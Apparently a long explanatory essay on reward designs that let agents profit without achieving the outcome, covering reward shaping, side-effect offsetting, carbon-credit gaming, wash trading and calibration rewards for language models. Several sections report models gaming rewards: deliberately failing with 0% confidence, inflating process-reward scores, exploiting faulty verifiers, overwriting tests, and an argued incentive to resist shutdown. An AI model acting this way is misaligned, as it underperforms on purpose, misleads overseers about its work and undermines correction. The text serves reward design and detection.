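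Skalse and colleagues proved that almost any bonus is hackable unless the rewards with and without it rank all policies in the same order. Potential-based bonuses meet this condition. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other added bonus may make a worse policy score highest, unless the designer knows more about the environment. They traced some well-known shaping failures to bonuses that were not potential-based.

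A bonus that adds nothing in the end can still be useful because it arrives before the final reward. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, such a bonus has the same effect as using the potentials as the agent's initial estimates of how good each state is.

Yadav and colleagues used this method to fix their turning reward. They defined an angle that equals the agent's angle to the goal inside the area and 180 degrees everywhere outside it, and rewarded the agent for reducing it. An agent that enters facing 120 degrees away from the goal earns 60 degrees' worth of reward for entering and another 120 for turning to face the goal. If it then leaves the area, it loses all 180 degrees' worth.

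Agents that had exploited the old reward could no longer do so. In a test with an older type of network, the success rate fell slightly, from 60.6% to 59.9%. A score that also counts how direct the agent's route was rose from 27.9 to 33.5.

Many designers do without this protection. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a running humanoid robot, notes that most successes in robot learning have used simpler bonuses that do not guarantee the best policy will stay the same.

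### Where the guarantee stops

The calculation leaves one term that the agent can influence, γᴺΦ(s_N), which depends on where the agent stops. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two possible endings. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a state with zero potential, the first ending gives a total reward of 1,000γ and the second gives 100 + 10γ. The agent therefore prefers the first ending whenever the discount factor γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1, and designers nearly always set it much higher.

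Grześ's solution is to set the potential to zero wherever a run stops, including when it runs out of time. The agent then loses the whole bonus on its last step. In the row of four positions, the step into the goal gives a reward of 100 − 9 = 91, so going straight there earns 97 in total, the same as with no bonus. A state where one run stops can keep its usual potential in other runs that pass through it. Grześ had earlier suggested setting the last shaping reward to zero instead, but this moves the problem back a step, because the states just before the endings can also have different potentials.

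Designers sometimes learn the potentials from data, so the potentials change during training. The bonuses cancel only if the agent loses on leaving a state exactly what it gained on entering. Suppose a state's potential is 5 when the agent arrives and 3 when it leaves. If the program subtracts the new figure, the agent keeps 2 points, and if this happens regularly, it can profit from a loop again. The program can avoid this by subtracting the figure it used on arrival. Grześ notes that learning with changing potentials can work under fairly mild conditions, and that the rule about endings applies to them too. A badly estimated potential may still slow the agent down by pointing it the wrong way at first.

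The method also cancels the bonus for loops the designer wants. A lap of the boat race ends in the cell where it began, so a potential that depends only on the boat's position gives no net bonus for it. To reward laps, the designer would have to include the number of completed laps in the state or make laps part of the outcome reward.

### The vase on the conveyor belt

In these loops, the agent undoes a step so that it can be paid for it again. A penalty can also give it a reason to undo a step just once. Designers who worry that an agent will damage things while doing its task sometimes subtract a penalty for its impact on its surroundings. At each step the agent then receives

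r − β·d,

where r is the reward for the task, d measures how far the current state is from a baseline, and β sets the weight of the penalty. A common baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing from the start.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) tested this idea with a vase on a conveyor belt. If nobody moves the vase, it falls off the end and breaks. The agent earns 50 points for taking it off the belt. The vase breaks in the baseline, so once the agent has saved it, the agent is penalized for the difference at every remaining step of the 20-step run. If it puts the vase back on the belt, it keeps the 50 points and the penalties stop.

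Suppose the penalty is 1 point a step and 15 steps remain. Leaving the vase somewhere safe earns 50 − 15 = 35 points, while putting it back quickly earns nearly 50. Krakovna and colleagues call the second strategy offsetting.

The researchers trained simple agents for 10,000 runs each, trying eight values of β for every type of penalty and keeping the one that worked best. A score of 1 meant the vase stayed off the belt, and 0 meant the agent put it back. An agent with no penalty scored 0.98, so the penalty caused agents to put the vase back.

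With the do-nothing baseline, five of the eight ways of measuring d that were tested led to offsetting, two avoided it and one avoided it some of the time. The two that avoided it penalised only changes that the agent could not reverse. The agent could always put the vase back, so there was no penalty for taking it off and nothing to offset.

Using the starting state as the baseline also prevented offsetting, but it caused a different problem in a second test, where the belt carried a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. With most measures, the agent took the dish away, because the world would have differed from its starting state if the customer had eaten the sushi.

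Only the stepwise baseline, which Krakovna and colleagues adapted from earlier work, worked in both tests. It compares the current state with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. The agent receives one penalty for taking the vase off the belt, when it collects the reward. After that, doing nothing leaves the vase where it is, so the agent has no continuing penalty to escape.

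Putting the vase back on the belt does no damage until the vase reaches the end, so the method also has to predict later effects. It simulates two futures in which the agent does nothing more, one with its latest action and one without. All eight measures prevented offsetting with this baseline. The environments were tiny, and the agents had a perfect model of what would happen if they did nothing, which a robot in a real house would lack.

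Two years later, much the same team argued against the stepwise baseline in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020). In one example, an agent has to open the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. A sensible agent closes the door behind it, and so undoes its own action.

The stepwise baseline penalizes the agent for the predicted breakage when it opens the door, and closing the door does not remove that penalty. Once the door is open, the vase would break even if the agent did nothing from then on, so leaving the door open adds no further penalty. The do-nothing baseline handles this correctly because it still compares the broken vase with a house that the agent never left.

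Krakovna and colleagues distinguish undoing the purpose of a task from undoing a means to it. Rescuing the vase was the purpose of the first task, while opening the door was only a way to get to the shop. They suggest going back to the do-nothing baseline, which allows both kinds of undoing, and relying on the task reward to discourage the agent from undoing the task's purpose. For example, the agent could earn a point for every step at which the vase is intact, instead of a single reward for moving it.

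Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, found three problems with rewarding an agent for keeping its work done. A reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its work may also be large enough to make it ignore other damage. Some tasks have no finished state to reward. And an agent that keeps receiving reward after the job is done has a reason to resist being switched off. They concluded that offsetting was still unsolved.

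A designer could instead take the 50 points back whenever the vase returned to the belt. The agent would then earn nothing for the time after the rescue. But it would have a reason to stop anyone else from putting the vase back, and the designer would still have to know in advance which effects of the task matter.

### Making waste gas in order to destroy it

Some chemical plants did this in the opposite order, making a waste gas so that they could be paid for destroying it. The gas, HFC-23, is a by-product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22. Under the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), projects in developing countries earned credits for cutting greenhouse gas emissions, and industrialised countries could count those credits towards their own targets.

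A credit stands for one tonne of carbon dioxide. Carbon Market Watch's *HFC-23 Offsets in the Context of the EU Emissions Trading Scheme* (2010) puts the warming effect of HFC-23 at 11,700 times that of carbon dioxide, so destroying one tonne of HFC-23 earned 11,700 credits. According to the Öko-Institut, a German research institute, such projects could cut emissions for less than €0.10 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, or less than €1,170 per tonne of HFC-23. If credits sold for €10 each, the plant would receive €117,000 for that tonne.

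Carbon Market Watch, a campaign group, estimated that profits from the credits were up to five times those from selling HCFC-22. At that ratio, a plant would make the refrigerant mainly to earn credits for destroying its waste gas, HFC-23. A plant that makes an extra tonne of HFC-23 and then destroys it leaves the same amount in the air as before. But the extra HCFC-22 still does harm, because it is a greenhouse gas about 1,800 times as strong as carbon dioxide.

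The evidence that plants responded to this incentive is fairly strong. *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011) used data from registered projects and found that plants made significantly less HFC-23 when they could not claim credits for destroying it. Another campaign group, EIA (2010), reported that several plants' yearly output of HCFC-22 matched the amount eligible for credits. Before they could earn credits, these plants had produced less or their output had varied more.

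Demand for refrigerant could explain a rise in output, but would not normally make output stop at the crediting limit. The World Bank, which had invested in these credits, defended the scheme. Some credits were genuine, since the plants also destroyed gas they would have made anyway and might otherwise have released.

The campaign group, then called CDM Watch, asked the United Nations to revise the method for calculating credits. Carbon Market Watch (2011) reports that a UN panel confirmed major loopholes and that the CDM's Executive Board suspended the method in 2010. The panel then drafted a new version for the board's meeting starting on 30 May 2011. Schneider recommended an ambitious benchmark for the amount of waste gas that could earn credits. If the benchmark is set at what a well-run plant would produce, a plant earns no credits for destroying the extra gas it chose to make.

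Russian plants earned credits under a separate Kyoto scheme, Joint Implementation. Schneider and Kollmuss (2015) found in *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects* that all the Russian projects destroying HFC-23 or sulphur hexafluoride, another strong greenhouse gas, produced unprecedented amounts of waste gas once it could earn credits. The Daily Star's *Carbon credits like 'printing money'* reports that all three projects in the study sharply increased the amounts they destroyed in 2011, the year after the CDM suspended its own method.

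Physics Today's *Loophole exploited in carbon-credit facilities* (2015) adds that at least two plants made more waste gas without a matching rise in their main product. This is better evidence than a rise in total output, because higher sales cannot explain it. Kollmuss said the researchers could not prove fraud, and Michael Yulkin of Russia's Environmental Investment Centre rejected the findings.

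Oversight was also weaker under Joint Implementation. Climate Home News' *Russia, Ukraine dodgy carbon offsets cost the climate* reports that national governments regulated 97% of the projects in a wider study of the scheme.

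## Choosing certain failure to secure a bonus

An agent can also remove the risk from its reward by fixing the outcome in advance. Guaranteeing failure removes the risk as well as guaranteeing success does, and is usually much easier. The agent benefits from this when the scheme also rewards something that failure makes easy, such as accurately forecasting its own result.

Developers of language models have built schemes like this. They often train a model by RL on questions with known answers, giving a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This rule doesn't penalize guessing, and models trained this way tend to state high confidence in nearly everything. A calibrated model, whose answers at 70% confidence are right 70% of the time, would serve users better. Some developers therefore add a separate bonus for accurate confidence.

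The model controls both its answer and the forecast of whether that answer is correct. If it writes an answer that is sure to be wrong and states 0% confidence, its forecast is perfect. Whether this earns more than an honest attempt depends on how the designer scores confidence.

### Two ways to score confidence

Let q be the stated confidence. The logarithmic score is ln q if the answer is right and ln(1 − q) if it is wrong, so it is never above zero. An answer at 90% confidence loses 0.11 if it is right and 2.30 if it is wrong, and the possible loss grows without limit as q approaches 1.

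The Brier score is the squared error, (y − q)², where q is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The designer subtracts it from the reward. An answer at 90% confidence loses 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, and no answer can lose more than 1.

Both rules are strictly proper, but they reliably reward honesty only when the forecaster can't influence the event. A model answering a question can always influence the event by lowering its own chance of being right.

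Suppose the model's best answer is right with probability p, and it honestly states p. With 1 for a right answer plus the logarithmic score, it expects

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

A deliberately wrong answer at zero confidence earns 0 for correctness and ln(1) = 0 for confidence. If the model has a probability p of answering correctly, an honest attempt has an expected score below 0 whenever p is less than about 0.65, so the model scores better on those questions by failing on purpose. The expected score for an honest attempt is lowest at p = 0.27, where it is −0.31.

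With the Brier score, the expected loss at any stated confidence is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

Honesty removes the first term on the right but not the second. An honest model's expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p², which always rises with p. Deliberate failure still earns 0, which is now the lowest expected reward an honest model can get.

The designer may want to give calibration more or less weight. If she multiplies the Brier score by λ, the honest expectation becomes

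p − λp(1 − p).

For λ up to 1, the expected reward never falls as p rises. Above 1, the perverse incentive returns, and the model does better by failing on purpose whenever p is below 1 − 1/λ. With λ = 2, this applies to every question the model has less than an even chance of answering correctly.

| Chance of being right | Logarithmic | Brier, λ = 1 | Brier, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.23 | 0.01 | −0.08 |
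| 25% | −0.31 | 0.06 | −0.13 |
| 50% | −0.19 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 65% | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| 80% | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Deliberate failure at 0% confidence | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model's exposure is the difference between its reward for a right answer and its reward for a wrong one, given its stated confidence q. With the Brier score, this difference is 1 − λ + 2λq, or 2q when λ = 1. The model can therefore hedge by stating lower confidence. When λ = 1, its exposure is 1.8 if it states 90% and zero if it states 0%. When λ = 2, a model that states 10% has an exposure of −0.6, so it earns 0.6 more if its answer is wrong.

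Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, proved the general rule for proper scores. The incentive to answer correctly survives if, after the confidence penalty, a right answer never earns less than a wrong one at the same stated confidence, meaning that exposure is never negative. When the chance of success rises slightly, an honest model's expected reward increases by that rise multiplied by its exposure. The model also adjusts its stated confidence, but this adds almost nothing because the old figure was already close to the best one.

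*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) relates the λ = 1 reward to a user's decision to accept or ignore an answer. Suppose she accepts an answer only when the stated confidence reaches a threshold t. She gains 1 − t if she accepts a right answer, loses t if she accepts a wrong one, and gets 0 if she ignores it. The model's reward is twice her average score over all thresholds from 0 to 1. She ignores answers given at 0% confidence, so the model earns nothing by failing deliberately and reporting 0%.

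### Accuracy and calibration in training

Damani and colleagues tested the λ = 1 reward on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They trained one version on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs placed among several irrelevant ones. They removed one of the needed paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that the model often had good reason to be uncertain. They trained another version on 15,000 mathematics problems from the Big-Math dataset. Each version wrote out its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence from 0 to 1.

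To measure calibration, the researchers sorted answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy. A calibration error of 0 is perfect.

| Test | Training reward | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | None | 39.7% | 0.53 |
| | Right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 |
| | Right answers and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 |
| Mathematics | None | 56.1% | 0.39 |
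| | Right answers only | 72.9% | 0.26 |
| | Right answers and Brier score | 72.7% | 0.10 |

The bonus reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point and made the model's stated confidence far more useful. Two other models gave similar results on HotpotQA. When the model rewarded only for right answers was asked to analyse its doubts, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34, so the improvement came mainly from the bonus.

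The researchers also tried rewarding calibration alone, starting from the model that was right 63% of the time. Its accuracy fell to zero as it produced empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, which is the best possible policy under that reward. When they applied the reward only to the analysis and the confidence, not the answer, accuracy stayed at 62.0%.

A small guessing game tested the logarithmic score. The model saw between zero and five past draws from five options with unknown probabilities and had to predict the next draw. The prompt also allowed it to answer −1 with confidence 0 if it was really unsure. With the Brier score, the model was right 34.4% of the time. With the logarithmic score, it answered −1 on almost every task, and its accuracy was zero. An honest attempt with a 34.4% chance of success has an expected score of about −0.30 under the logarithmic score, so answering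 −1 was the better choice.

On HotpotQA, the logarithmic score only reduced accuracy from 63.0% to 59.5%, and Damani and colleagues saw no sign of deliberate failure. They concluded that a reward that permits deliberate failure may often not cause it. Unlike the guessing game's prompt, though, the HotpotQA prompt didn't tell the model about the escape route. This HotpotQA test also included both of the paragraphs needed to answer each question, so a model that gives up only on hard questions would look fairly normal on it.

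### Giving up on hard questions

In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) checked for this by separating questions by difficulty. They trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, on HotpotQA questions with two paragraphs removed at random. Questions that lost a relevant paragraph were harder. The table gives the accuracy under each reward.

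| Training reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Right answers and Brier score, λ = 1 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Right answers and Brier score, λ = 2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Right answers and logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier score alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The results follow the order the algebra predicts. With λ = 1, the model has no incentive to fail, and accuracy barely changed. Doubling λ reduced the number of right answers by 16% on easy questions and 54% on hard ones. The logarithmic score, which makes failing the higher-reward choice on the widest range of questions, reduced accuracy the most among the rewards that also gave credit for right answers.

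The researchers chose three questions from the last step of training with λ = 2 to illustrate this. The model answered the first with the same company name in all eight attempts, at 60% or 70% confidence. On the second, it wrote "Unknown" or something similar in six of eight attempts, each time with 0% confidence. On the third, it did so in all eight.

Results from a larger model, Qwen3-4B, are consistent with the suspicion about the earlier HotpotQA test. With the logarithmic score, its accuracy on easy questions fell from 66.6% to 62.8%, much like the drop Damani and colleagues saw. On hard questions, it fell by about half, from 21.3% to 10.5%.

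Other results suggest that a perverse incentive makes deliberate failure likely but not certain. On DeepMath, a set of harder mathematics problems, both the logarithmic score and λ = 2 reduced Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy to almost zero. On Big-Math, λ = 2 made almost no difference, even on hard problems that the model solved only about 32% of the time and where giving up would have increased its reward. Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model, gave up on many HotpotQA questions with λ = 2 but not with the logarithmic score, although the logarithmic score gives a stronger incentive to do so.

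The logarithmic score did no harm once Tan and colleagues limited its size. They kept stated confidence at least 1/202 away from 0 and 1 and multiplied the score by about 0.19, so the largest possible penalty equalled the reward for a right answer. Accuracy was then 62.7%, 42.0% and 20.9% on the three difficulty levels.

Tan and colleagues counted "Unknown" as wrong, though it is arguably a good answer when the needed paragraphs are missing, and some users would prefer it to a guess. The model could instead have given its best guess with 20% confidence, which gives the same warning and is sometimes right. The losses on easy questions are also hard to defend by arguing that "Unknown" is a good answer.

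Some designers explicitly reward abstention. Damani and colleagues tried a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer. The 0.5 is a risk-free bonus that the designer wants the model to take whenever its chance of being right is below one half. But a model that has learned to abstain on difficult questions may stop attempting them, and so never learn to solve them.

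### Search agents and the "safe failure" loophole

The λ = 1 reward looked safe in these experiments. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) then used it in *The Confidence Dichotomy* to train agents that search a copy of Wikipedia before they answer, and several became much less accurate.

The researchers noticed that under this reward a right answer at 0% confidence earns 1 − 1 = 0, exactly what a wrong answer at 0% confidence earns. They called this a "safe failure" loophole and designed a margin-separated reward to close it:

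- a right answer earns 1 + β₁[1 − (1 − q)²]
- a wrong answer earns −β₂q²

where β₁ and β₂ are positive weights. A right answer now earns at least 1 and a wrong answer at most 0, whatever the stated confidence. They also tried the ordinary Brier reward with λ = 1/3.

The table shows accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of general-knowledge questions, with calibration error in brackets.

| Model | Right answers only | Brier, λ = 1 | Brier, λ = 1/3 | Margin-separated |
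|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 43.1% (0.53) | 22.3% (0.09) | 44.5% (0.31) | 45.5% (0.30) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61.1% (0.36) | 65.2% (0.22) | 67.7% (0.28) | 69.3% (0.24) |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.7% (0.45) | 28.5% (0.12) | 44.2% (0.27) | 45.5% (0.27) |

With λ = 1, the 3B model lost about half its accuracy and became very well calibrated, as expected of a model that often fails and predicts that it will. The 7B model improved on this test but fell from 40.7% to 24.4% on SimpleQA-verified, a set of factual questions it had not trained on. Across three models and three tests, λ = 1 gave lower accuracy than rewarding only right answers in eight of nine cases. The margin-separated reward never lowered accuracy by more than 0.7 percentage points and reduced calibration error in every case.

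The new reward is less new than it looks. If the two weights are equal, with β for both, it pays

(1 + β)y − β(y − q)².

This is the weighted Brier reward with λ = β/(1 + β), multiplied by a constant. Its margin comes from keeping λ below 1, which the λ = 1/3 version also does. If β₁ and β₂ differ, a model no longer gets the highest expected reward by stating its true confidence. For example, when β₂ is twice β₁, a model with a 50% chance of being right does best by stating 33%.

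### Why training gets stuck

With λ = 1, a model that honestly reports its chance p of being correct has an expected reward of p², so deliberate failure should never beat a real attempt. The published figures suggest that this is correct and that training on this reward failed to find the better policy. Average reward under λ = 1 is accuracy minus the average Brier score. On Natural Questions, the 3B model trained on that reward would score 0.223 − 0.091 = 0.132. The 3B model trained on the margin-separated reward was more accurate and would score 0.455 − 0.303 = 0.152 under the same rule. Leaving aside penalties for badly formatted answers, the margin-separated reward produced the higher-scoring model in seven of the nine comparisons.

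A likely reason is that the p² result assumes honest confidence, and models start out overconfident. A model that states q when its true chance is p expects

p² − (q − p)²,

which is negative whenever q is more than twice p. Before training, the 3B search agent was right on 34% of Natural Questions and stated about 90% confidence on answers that were wrong. If it stated 90% on everything, it would expect about −0.20 per question. Giving up at 0% confidence would raise that to 0. Trying just as hard and stating 34% would raise it to 0.12, but then the model has to learn how likely each answer is to be right. Giving up takes the same few words on every question.

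The training method makes this worse. It generates several responses to a question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. When most of the responses are confident and wrong, answering "Unknown" with 0% confidence earns an above-average reward. Once the model mostly gives such responses, it rarely produces the honest attempts that would have earned more.

A smaller λ makes choosing certain failure less likely but doesn't rule it out. A fully confident attempt earns a higher average reward than giving up only if p, the probability of a right answer, is above λ/(1 + λ), which is one half for λ = 1 and one quarter for λ = 1/3. The margin-separated reward guarantees that a right answer scores higher than a wrong one, but an overconfident attempt at a very hard question can still score lower on average than an honest failure.

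The reward for improvement is also small on hard questions. Raising the chance of success, p, from 5% to 10% adds 0.05 to the expected reward if the designer rewards only right answers, but only 0.0075 under p². Tan and colleagues tried another reward that never makes failure the better choice, but it gives only about half of p² when p is small. On easy DeepMath problems, the model trained on it reached 33.1% accuracy, compared with 53.1% for the model rewarded only for right answers.

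*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) proves that accuracy and calibration partly conflict while a model is overconfident, provided its more confident responses are more often right. Training can reduce the model's average confidence by making its less confident responses more common, but those are more often wrong. Tan and colleagues add that the model then has fewer right answers to learn from, which slows its progress.

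Overconfidence can't be the whole explanation. Damani and colleagues' model also started out very overconfident, but it didn't get stuck. Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, one of the models that failed as a search agent, and found λ = 1 harmless. Search may be part of the difference. Xuan and colleagues found that it made models more confident in wrong answers, whereas being able to run code made them less so, and they think noisy search results give an agent more ways to end up with a poor policy. Both Damani's and Tan's teams also left out a rescaling step from the standard training method, and Damani and colleagues thought leaving it out might help with badly miscalibrated examples.

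Chance also plays a part. In some of Tan and colleagues' first runs, average stated confidence settled near 10% for hundreds of steps while accuracy kept rising. The model had apparently treated a 0–100 scale as 0–10, and the lower figure happened to earn more reward at first. The problem did not recur in most reruns. The search agents' halved accuracy calls for some caution for the same reason, but chance is a less likely explanation there because λ = 1 did badly with all three models.

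### Robots that stand still

Designers usually reward a simulated walking robot for moving forward and add a survival bonus for every time step in which it hasn't fallen. A robot that stands still is certain to make no progress, but it collects the bonus with little risk of falling.

*Learning to Locomote* (2020) tested a simulated two-legged walker with the bonus set to 0, 1 and 5 per step. The walker did far better with 1 than with 0 or 5. With no bonus, it tended to learn to fall forward, which briefly earns a reward for speed. With a bonus of 5, it tended to stand still.

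A large bonus for staying upright discourages the robot from walking, even though it would also collect the bonus while walking, because walking risks a fall, which ends the run. *REvolve* (2024) gives the reward for a simulated humanoid as 15 points per step for staying upright plus 3.125 times its forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort. Suppose a run lasts up to 1,000 steps and the robot can either stand throughout or walk at a speed of 1. Ignoring the effort penalty, standing earns 15,000 points. Walking earns 18.125 points per step, so it earns more in total only if the robot stays up for at least 828 steps on average. With a bonus of 1 instead of 15, the robot would need to stay up for only 243.

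A robot that has just begun to learn falls over quickly. If it lasts 300 steps, walking earns it about 5,400 points under the larger bonus, far less than standing. Under the smaller bonus, the same walk earns about 1,240 points, compared with 1,000 for standing. A skilled walker would earn the most under either bonus, but the robot has to go through a long period of falling to become one. Like the search agents, it can settle on a safe policy even though a different one would earn more.

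### Payments for format and reasoning steps

Language models can also earn a bonus for how they present an answer. A format reward is given for putting the answer and the confidence in the right places, so that a program can read them. Right and wrong answers can both earn it, so it doesn't encourage failure, but a model can also get it without doing the task. Tan and colleagues trained Gemma 4 E2B with only a format reward and a calibration reward, the Brier score. The model got 0% of the HotpotQA questions right, though more than 99.9% of its responses were readable after a program repaired small errors. The calibration reward caused the failure, and the format reward did not prevent it.

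Rewards for reasoning steps work much like shaping rewards. A second model, called a process reward model, scores each step of a solution. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) reports that when researchers trained models with one such scorer, the average reward climbed from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. With another scorer, the reward reached the maximum of 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to 0%. Because the models could earn the full reward without any correct answers, it gave them no stake in the result.

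The researchers then reworded solutions without changing their mathematics. Training had raised the average score from 0.246 to 0.641, and rewording reduced it to 0.472, so about 43% of the gain came from style. The rest of the gain came from content, but that content was not necessarily correct, since a scorer can also give high marks to wrong mathematics.

This is partly a fault in the scorer, so it fits decoupling only loosely. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes a purer case of a bad scorer. During training, the share of answers that a faulty checker accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. The model received the outcome reward itself for wrong answers, with no separate bonus.

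## How to detect it

### Checks before launch

The simplest way to check for decoupling before paying anyone is to list a few policies that cannot be doing the task and calculate what each would earn. Examples are doing nothing, undoing every step, and holding two equal and opposite positions. If any of these earns more than an honest attempt, some agent will probably find it. This check would have taken one line of arithmetic for the PJM electricity trades.

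*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) describes two training tasks that show how the check works. In the first, a language model answers patients who suggest a diagnosis along with their question. Half of the suggestions are right. The model earns 1 point for matching a physician's answer, and half a point if it gets the answer wrong but agrees with the patient. A model that agreed with every patient would earn 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 points per question without knowing any medicine. A model that ignored the suggestions, and never happened to make the patient's mistake, would have to be right more than 75% of the time to score higher.

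In the second task, the model writes programs. It earns 3 points if a program passes its tests and half a point if the program compiles, meaning that the computer can run it. A program that does nothing earns the half point, but so does a serious attempt that compiles. The model could also solve about 12% of the problems before training, which adds 0.36 points to a serious attempt on average. Trying therefore earns more on average than doing nothing if more than 28% of serious attempts compile. This bonus passes the check, although the task has a separate loophole because the model can overwrite the tests.

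Another check is to train, or imagine, an agent that is rewarded only with the bonus and see what outcome it produces. In the medical task, it would agree with everybody and be right half the time. In the programming task, it would write trivial programs and solve nothing. The bonus for compiling is still the safer of the two, even though its result looks worse, because a serious program usually compiles anyway, whereas disagreeing with a patient puts the half point at risk. Damani and colleagues' calibration bonus was similar. It was mostly harmless when combined with a reward for right answers, though ruinous when used alone. The check shows the designer what behavior the bonus encourages, but she then has to ask whether doing the task endangers the bonus, as walking does for a robot that earns points for staying upright.

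Both checks can miss problems because they cover only the policies the designer thinks of. They also compare finished policies, whereas a learning agent starts out bad at the task and may give up early, as the search agents did. It therefore makes sense to compare the do-nothing policy with an unskilled policy as well as an expert one.

American regulators now expect exchanges to do some of this detection. An exchange for derivatives (contracts whose value depends on something else, such as a price or an event) must file its reward programmes with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) before launching them. On 12 August 2026, CFTC staff issued a letter on these filings. Larsen, Molesworth and colleagues (2026) explain in *CFTC Advisory on Incentive Programs for Prediction Markets* that the staff want exchanges to identify the trading behaviour each reward may encourage and design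 their surveillance around it. The staff were also wary of programmes that guarantee market makers a profit or cover their losses.

Chmiel (2026), in *CFTC Puts Prediction-Market Rewards Under the Microscope*, adds that the letter warned about bonuses for reaching a volume target and recommended a closer look at traders who cluster near one. Suppose an exchange pays $1,000 to anyone who trades $1 million in a month. A trader who has reached $990,000 can earn the bonus by trading another $10,000, which costs $10 at a fee of 0.1%. The bonus would look harmless in a check that ignored the target, because it averages 0.1% of volume, the same as the fee. The letter creates no new obligations, but the staff recommended that exchanges review their programmes and file any amendments by 14 September.

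### Measuring exposure

Once a scheme is running, the basic measurement is the slope of an agent's total gain on the outcome,

b = Cov(G, x) / Var(x).

The covariance on top measures how far the gain G and the outcome x move together, and the variance underneath measures how much x moves. Their ratio is the slope of the line that best fits a plot of gain against outcome. If the outcome has only two values, such as win and lose, the slope is the difference between the gains in the two cases. The gain has to include every account the agent controls, and those of any partners who share the proceeds.

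On Polymarket, a prediction market, customers buy shares that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not. *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading* (Sirolly, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes two accounts, Mazric and Therzia, that traded with each other on 16 May 2025 before a baseball game between the Mets and the Yankees. Mazric bought 33,970 shares in one team at 56 cents each, and Therzia bought 33,970 shares in the other at 44 cents each. Both held their shares until the game ended.

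| | Mazric's team wins | Mazric's team loses | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazric | +$14,947 | −$19,023 | +$33,970 |
| Therzia | −$14,947 | +$19,023 | −$33,970 |
| **Both** | **0** | **0** | **0** |

Each account on its own looks like it belongs to a serious gambler. If Polymarket had paid half a cent for every share traded, each account would have received about $170, and the pair would have made $340 whoever won. The two belong to a group of 514 accounts, identified by Sirolly and colleagues, that traded $109 million, almost all of it with one another. The average account in the group gained or lost $17,134, while the group as a whole gained $1,347.

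Somebody with a slope of zero may still bear risk. For example, a person who profits from a large price change in either direction may have a slope of zero but lose money if the price doesn't change. The slope can also mislead when an executive has a collar, because the executive is exposed to small changes in the share price but not to large ones. Calculating the gain at several outcomes avoids both mistakes. If an agent fails on purpose every time, the outcome never varies and there is no slope to measure, so the designer has to calculate what the agent would have earned by succeeding.

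Knowing which accounts belong together is harder. An executive's private contract with a bank may never appear in the company's records. On Polymarket, 1.33 million accounts had traded by October 2025, which makes about 880 billion possible pairs. In many unrelated pairs, one account's gains will offset the other's losses by chance, so a search for offsetting results would flag many innocent people.

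### Closed groups on Polymarket

Sirolly and colleagues, most of them at Columbia University, tried to detect this from who trades with whom. They collected all 67.7 million Polymarket trades from November 2022 to 12 October 2025, worth $15.5 billion. Polymarket records trades on a blockchain, a public ledger that shows each account's address but not its owner. Polymarket did not check customers' identities and charged no trading fees, so one person could open thousands of accounts and trade between them at almost no cost.

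Wash traders repeatedly open and close positions, but so do market makers. In the 2012 American presidential election, two of the largest traders on Intrade, an earlier prediction market, closed more than half of their positions within the same second. They were profiting from price differences between contracts, which is legal. The study therefore also relies on the fact that wash traders deal mainly with their own partners, forming nearly closed groups, while an honest trader deals with whoever offers the best price.

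The method has three steps. First, each account gets a starting score between 0 and 1, which is the share of its volume in markets where it closed a position at least once. Closing means cutting the position by at least 99.5% from its peak. Second, a program recalculates every score as

½ × (the account's starting score) + ½ × (its trading partners' average score),

where partners count in proportion to the volume traded with them. It repeats this until the scores settle, which took 12 rounds.

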